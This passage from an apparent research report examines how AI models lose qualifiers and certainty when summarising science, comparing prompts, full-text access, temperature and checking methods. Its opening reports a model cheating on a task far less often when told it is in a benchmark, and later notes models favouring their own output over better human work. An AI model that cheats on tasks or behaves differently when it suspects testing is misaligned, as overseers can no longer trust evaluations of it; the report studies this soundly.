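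The suspicion could also raise the rate. A model that thinks nothing around it is real might see no harm in taking a password, and would then behave better in real work than it did in the test. The little direct evidence available suggests that suspicion lowers the rate instead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, on a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts normally and in 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it measured cheating on a task, so the ratio doesn't apply to sandboxes. The result is still enough to make 3.1% an unreliable upper limit for a regulator to use.

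Verbal ratings can mislead in a similar way. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low rather than very low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. "Anthropic rates the risk as low" would be an accurate summary, but a regulator who read only that would probably feel reassured, even though the rating had worsened.

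An AI system that explains findings about AI may not be neutral. This concern applies to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a review by Claude of the company's own risk assessment.

### Can a model pick out what matters?

An overseer who doesn't know which qualifier is decisive could ask the model. The model would then have to judge what is important as well as what is true, and current models seem to be weaker at judging importance. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their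 own output to better work by people, so a model may choose its own explanation over a specialist's even when the specialist's is better.

The scores are rising quickly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the leading models had averaged 65%. The tasks also include things like graphic design, so the averages are weak evidence of how well a model would explain research to an official. But METR (2026), which evaluates AI models before their release, also saw the difficulty with priorities. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. The same model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could do. An overseer who has seen a model do brilliant technical work could easily put too much trust in its sense of what matters.

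Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Critical Limitations within Scientific Research?*, tested the same judgement more directly. They planted serious weaknesses in 500 papers on language technology, for example by removing an important comparison or swapping in an unsuitable dataset. Human annotators checked that each planted weakness was the most critical one of its kind in the paper. The models were told which aspect of the paper to look at, such as the experimental design, and had three attempts to name the weakness. GPT-4o found 52% of the weaknesses and people found 86%.

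GPT-4o's score rose to 64% when it could read related papers. With the same help, a system that divided the work among several copies of a smaller model scored 78%. These models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do much better. But the test was easier than an overseer's real task, because nobody tells an overseer that the problem lies in the experimental design.

Graders who checked a sample by hand judged that GPT-4o had identified 46% of the weaknesses in language technology papers but only 31% in biomedical ones. The biomedical figure appears to rest on 16 examples, so the gap could be due to chance. Giving GPT-4o related papers to read raised the biomedical figure to 50%.

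Xu and colleagues also compared the models' criticisms with those of real reviewers at a machine-learning conference. For GPT-4o, only about 16% of the limitations on either list appeared on both. A criticism that no reviewer made can still be a good one, so the graders also rated how sound GPT-4o's points were. The average rating was 2.84 out of 5, or nearly 4 when the model was given related papers. A non-expert overseer who can't quickly discard the weak points, as a specialist can, may have to treat them all as equally serious. They could then hold up a good project over a trivial objection and approve another whose real flaw wasn't on the list.

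## What reduces the loss?

The best-supported remedy is to give a model the full text of its sources and specific instructions about what to preserve. A general request for accuracy can make a summary worse. Researchers have also suggested special training, and review by a paper's authors could also help, but nobody appears to have tested either on AI summaries or explanations of research.

### General and specific instructions

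Peters and Chin-Yee tested three prompts: a plain request for a summary, an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, and an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. They included the second because its wording had improved accuracy in earlier research. The third nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalised conclusion, and the table shows how many of their summaries did.

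| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

The request for accuracy had by far the largest effect on DeepSeek, whose count rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell almost to the level of the abstracts. Working step by step helped only LLaMA.

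Part of the increase comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo narrowing fewer broad conclusions, which isn't a fault. Across all 200 abstracts, it widened 23 conclusions after the plain request and 33 after the request for accuracy, while the number it narrowed fell from 9 to 2. A faithful summary should leave a broad claim broad, but doing so raises the total just as a new overgeneralisation does.

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one. They haven't tested this explanation. A simpler possibility is that the word "inaccuracies" doesn't indicate that tense and scope matter. They tried only one request for accuracy, so other wordings might work better.

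Belem and colleagues had more success when they told the models what to preserve. They added three short instructions to their requests: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. Averaged over five models, the share of scientific findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

The researchers conclude that prompting rebalances errors rather than preventing them. This slightly understates the prompt's effect, since it removed about a fifth of the changes in paraphrases and a third of those in news. But it did bring increases and decreases in certainty closer to balance. In paraphrases, increases fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while decreases fell only from 23.9% to 20.7%. Increases fell mostly when the researchers added the instruction about certainty. They never tested that instruction on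 its own, so it may work only in combination with the others.

Basing the prompt on a detailed standard may help too, as Ágústsdóttir and colleagues did with the Cochrane guidelines. But their trial had no plain prompt for comparison, so the guidelines may not be the reason for ChatGPT-4o's good results.

Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense. This would almost certainly improve a model's score on their test, which counts present-tense results, but it wouldn't restore a missing dose or comparison. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025), a pilot study of seven prompts, scores summaries by how closely their words and meaning match a reference text. A summary could also score well on this measure while leaving out "through 26 weeks".

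### Why the results on temperature conflict

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of candidates. Temperature controls how random the choice is. If candidate i has a score zᵢ, the model chooses it with probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose a model choosing between "reduces" and "reduced" picks "reduces" 60% of the time when T is 1. At 0.7, it would pick "reduces" about 64% of the time. As T approaches zero, the choice becomes fixed, so the model always writes "reduces". Researchers call this greedy decoding.

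Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a temperature of 0.7. If half the summaries had such a conclusion at 0.7, about 19% would at zero. By contrast, Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion of certainty by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the extra changes made findings sound more certain.

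The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. Peters and Chin-Yee tested summaries of whole abstracts for overgeneralisation. Belem and colleagues used mostly different models to rewrite single sentences and looked for changes in certainty. Their comparison setting was also more random than Peters and Chin-Yee's, with a temperature of 1 and only the least likely words excluded.

Both results could be right. A temperature of zero removes occasional slips, but it also makes a model use its most likely wording every time. That helps if the wording keeps the past tense and hurts if it drops the hedge. Neither study checked this. Researchers could settle the conflict by running the same models on the same abstracts at several temperatures and scoring every summary for both scope and certainty. Until then, the evidence doesn't justify recommending zero for all summaries and explanations,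 and most chatbot users can't change the setting anyway.

### Full documents with instructions

Singha Roy and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 answer 61 research questions in four ways. The models either searched the web as usual or, with web search turned off, received the full text of the documents that their original reports had cited. The researchers tested each setup with and without extra instructions to state the setting in which a result was shown, point out disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and say when the evidence didn't support one.

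The table gives the percentage of main conclusions that were materially smoothed, meaning that they lacked an important qualification or had a worse fault.

| What the model had | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29 | 61 |
| Web search and instructions | 26 | 44 |
| Full documents | 23 | 51 |
| Full documents and instructions | 12 | 25 |

For both models, combining instructions with documents helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Instructions alone lowered Luna's figure by about 4 percentage points and documents alone by 6, but together they lowered it by 17. This makes sense because a model can't state the conditions of an experiment if it has only a search snippet. The need for both may also explain why full articles didn't prevent overgeneralisation in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, where the models had the text but no instructions about scope.

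The reports written with documents and instructions were 30% to 40% longer than the originals, so they didn't improve by saying less, though they contained slightly fewer main conclusions. For a question about how hospitals could train a shared model without pooling patient data, Luna recommended much the same combination of safeguards each time. Only the version with both documents and instructions added that the sources did not support claiming that these safeguards eliminate the technical or legal risks.

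The combination doesn't improve every claim. When Luna compared two papers on training reasoning models, it first wrote that one method appeared stronger on broad benchmarks. Given the documents alone, it explained that differences in testing ruled out a controlled comparison, and this version got a perfect score. After the researchers added the instructions, the closest claim was a vaguer judgement about which paper was "more explanatory", and it scored worse.

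The same AI judge scored every version, and the instructions listed much the same qualities as its scoring rules, so some of the gain may come from wording that suits the judge. The models also received only documents they had already found, so the remedy doesn't recover evidence that a search misses.

### Fixed words for certainty

Some expert bodies use set terms for certainty, which makes it easier to spot when a summary changes them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has one scale for likelihood, on which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. It has another for confidence, which runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes the quality and amount of evidence and how far experts agree. A simple program could check whether a summary had changed "medium confidence" to "high confidence", but no program could reliably do the same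 for ordinary phrases such as "our results point to".

Once a statement loses its confidence level, it is hard to restore. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, hid the confidence levels in 300 IPCC statements and asked models to supply them. The best model without web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 48.7% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four levels used. Most models guessed too high, especially for statements with low or medium confidence, and longer reasoning made this worse. With web search, Gemini was right 89.3% of the time, perhaps partly because it could find the original statements. These models are now old, and the test didn't measure how often summaries drop confidence levels.

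Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of predicted probabilities, such as the risk of a flood, and asked for one term for the likelihood and another for how certain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 for its choice of likelihood terms, and its choices closely matched the probabilities experts attach to these words. Most of the other models were much smaller and did worse.

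No model scored above 0.40 on the terms for certainty, which ranged from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". Models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain". But the test was harsh, because the terms had no agreed numerical meaning and the scoring penalised models for leaving any unused. Even the least certain predictions had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a sensible person might never have chosen "completely uncertain" either. Scoring the answers by the spread of the predictions instead raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.37 to 0.57.

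Medicine has a similar system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Cochrane's plain-language summaries express these ratings in standard wording. According to *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness*, when a large effect has high certainty, the summary states without qualification that the treatment causes a large reduction or increase. "Probably" usually marks moderate certainty and "may" low certainty. When certainty is very low, the summary says it is unclear whether the treatment has an effect. A model that deletes "may" from one of these sentences therefore presents low-certainty evidence as high-certainty evidence.

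Having a model copy the experts' grade of the evidence is safer than asking it to assign its own. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that researchers could recover the strength of evidence from models' internal representations, but not from the grades the models gave.

Readers may not understand the official wording as experts intend. In two randomised trials, one in Norway and one in the United States, adults read about a study of whether wearing glasses lowers the risk of catching COVID-19. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports that, compared with no explicit statement, a plain-language statement about the evidence doubled readers' odds of recognising that not enough was known to be sure (odds ratio 2.05). Almost all of this effect came from the US trial, where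 the odds ratio was 3.86, compared with 1.02 in Norway. GRADE wording had a combined odds ratio of 1.34, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 2.28, so it could have helped a good deal or done slight harm.

Terms for certainty also don't indicate the size of an effect. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues recall the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer put processed meat in its top category of carcinogens. The category meant experts were sure processed meat can cause cancer, but many people thought it meant the risk was large. A summary that repeated the label accurately could cause the same misunderstanding unless it also gave the increase in risk.

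### Checking claims against the source

Another approach is to let the model write a draft, then compare each claim with the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues found that Luna and Sonnet 5 improved their reports when they revised them using evidence extracted by SmoothScore. When the models revised without new material, the graders' scores barely changed. Giving them the full cited documents raised Luna's score by 4.1 points and Sonnet 5's by 9.7, no more than the extracted evidence did. The extracted evidence was also much shorter, at about 11,000 tokens for Luna, compared with 117,000 for the full documents.

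The saving is smaller than it looks, because other models first had to read every document to extract that evidence. The test measured the overall quality of the reports, so it doesn't show how many overstated claims the revision removed.

For a single summary, a checklist is simpler. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty. Most are about overstatement, such as whether the summary omits hedges or presents a preliminary finding as an established fact. Because some recent GPT models add so much caution, a checklist should also include a question about whether the summary casts doubt on something the source states firmly.

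A person with the source open can answer such questions, but an automatic checker will miss a lot. When Fox and colleagues tested checking methods on medical notes, the most sensitive one flagged just over a third of the notes that had an omission. An official with limited time would do better to check the one or two claims that could change the decision.

A paper's authors could probably spot a missing limit or a misused term in a summary. But scientists usually approve their university's press releases, and a third of the releases on correlational studies that Sumner and colleagues examined overstated causation. Authors may be better at catching errors that make their work look weak than those that make it look strong. They also can't review millions of private chatbot answers. They could approve one plain-language summary of each paper for AI systems to quote, though this is only a proposal.

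### Rejecting or penalising changes in certainty

Belem and colleagues suggest several remedies that they did not test. One is to show a model a few examples of rewrites that preserve certainty. Another is to generate several rewrites and have a second model reject any that change the certainty. If each rewrite independently had a 40% chance of changing it, all four rewrites in a set would do so less than 3% of the time. In practice the failure rate would be higher, because some sentences are difficult on every attempt and the second model may misjudge rewrites.

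Developers could also train a model to avoid such changes. A simple version would reward each rewrite by

reward = q − λ|δ|,

where q measures how good the rewrite is in other respects, δ is the change in certainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. The formula penalises both increases and decreases, since a penalty on increases alone would encourage needless caution. A model could avoid any penalty by copying the source, so q has to reward plain language. Someone also has to measure δ, and people agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain. A model trained against a flawed measure could learn to satisfy it without preserving what readers understand.

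*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), the nearest existing work, describes a way to train models to add hedges that match their own uncertainty. When a model summarises or explains a source, its hedges should instead match the source's uncertainty. Even if the model is confident that a drug works, it must keep the "may" from a cautious paper about it.

### Cost and coverage

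| Remedy | Main cost | What it can address | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific instructions | A few sentences in the prompt | Widened claims and changes in certainty | Limits absent from the text supplied |
| Full documents | More text to process, and access to paywalled papers | Omitted conditions and smoothing | Relevant studies that nobody found |
| Fixed terms | Agreement among experts in advance | Changes in certainty | Missing populations, comparisons and sizes |
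| Checking each claim | Staff time or extra model runs | Any loss visible in the source | Weaknesses the source doesn't mention |
| Author review | Hours of an expert's time | Omissions and term shift | Exaggeration by the authors themselves |
| Training | Only developers can do it | Changes in certainty | Errors that the measure can't detect |

Specific instructions are the obvious place to start because they are easy to add to a prompt. They probably do little to reduce term shift, since a summary that keeps the original wording also keeps the words that the reader will misunderstand. Users could ask the model to explain each technical term and say what it doesn't imply, but nobody appears to have tested this on readers from another field.

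Switching models is also easy and can reduce the loss as much as any of these remedies. Luna with ordinary web search smoothed 29% of its main conclusions, not much more than Sonnet 5 did with full documents and instructions. But Claude models did best in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, so a ranking from one task doesn't carry over to another.

An organisation can run its own comparison by putting qualifiers in test documents and counting how many remain in the summaries. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) gives instructions for writing such documents. Its example is a claim that use of digital advice tools rose 12% among retail clients in the Asia-Pacific region in one quarter of 2025, which might become a 12% rise everywhere in a careless summary. Each document contains at least three or four such claims.

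### A finding rewritten for an official

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether staff should upload full papers when they use AI research tools. A short summary of Singha Roy and colleagues' experiment might say that full documents and careful instructions stop AI from exaggerating. This version would serve the ministry better:

In reports on 61 questions about AI research, two AI research tools, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, exaggerated less when they had the full text of their sources and detailed instructions to stay within the evidence. With both, 12% of Luna's main conclusions and 25% of Sonnet 5's lacked an important qualification or had a worse fault, compared with 29% and 61% with ordinary web search. Full text or instructions alone helped much less. The improvement is more certain than the exact percentages, because an AI system did the scoring, and a person who checked a sample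 agreed with only about three in five of the faults it found. The experiment did not cover policy questions or test whether the tools find the right documents. The case for uploading full papers would be weak if a trial on the ministry's own questions showed little improvement.

The rewrite leaves out the name of the benchmark, the average scores and the scoring procedure, none of which would change the ministry's choice. It keeps the figures for web search because 25% on its own could sound like a failure. The last sentence gives the result that would change the conclusion, which the ministry could check for in a small trial before asking all its staff to change how they work.
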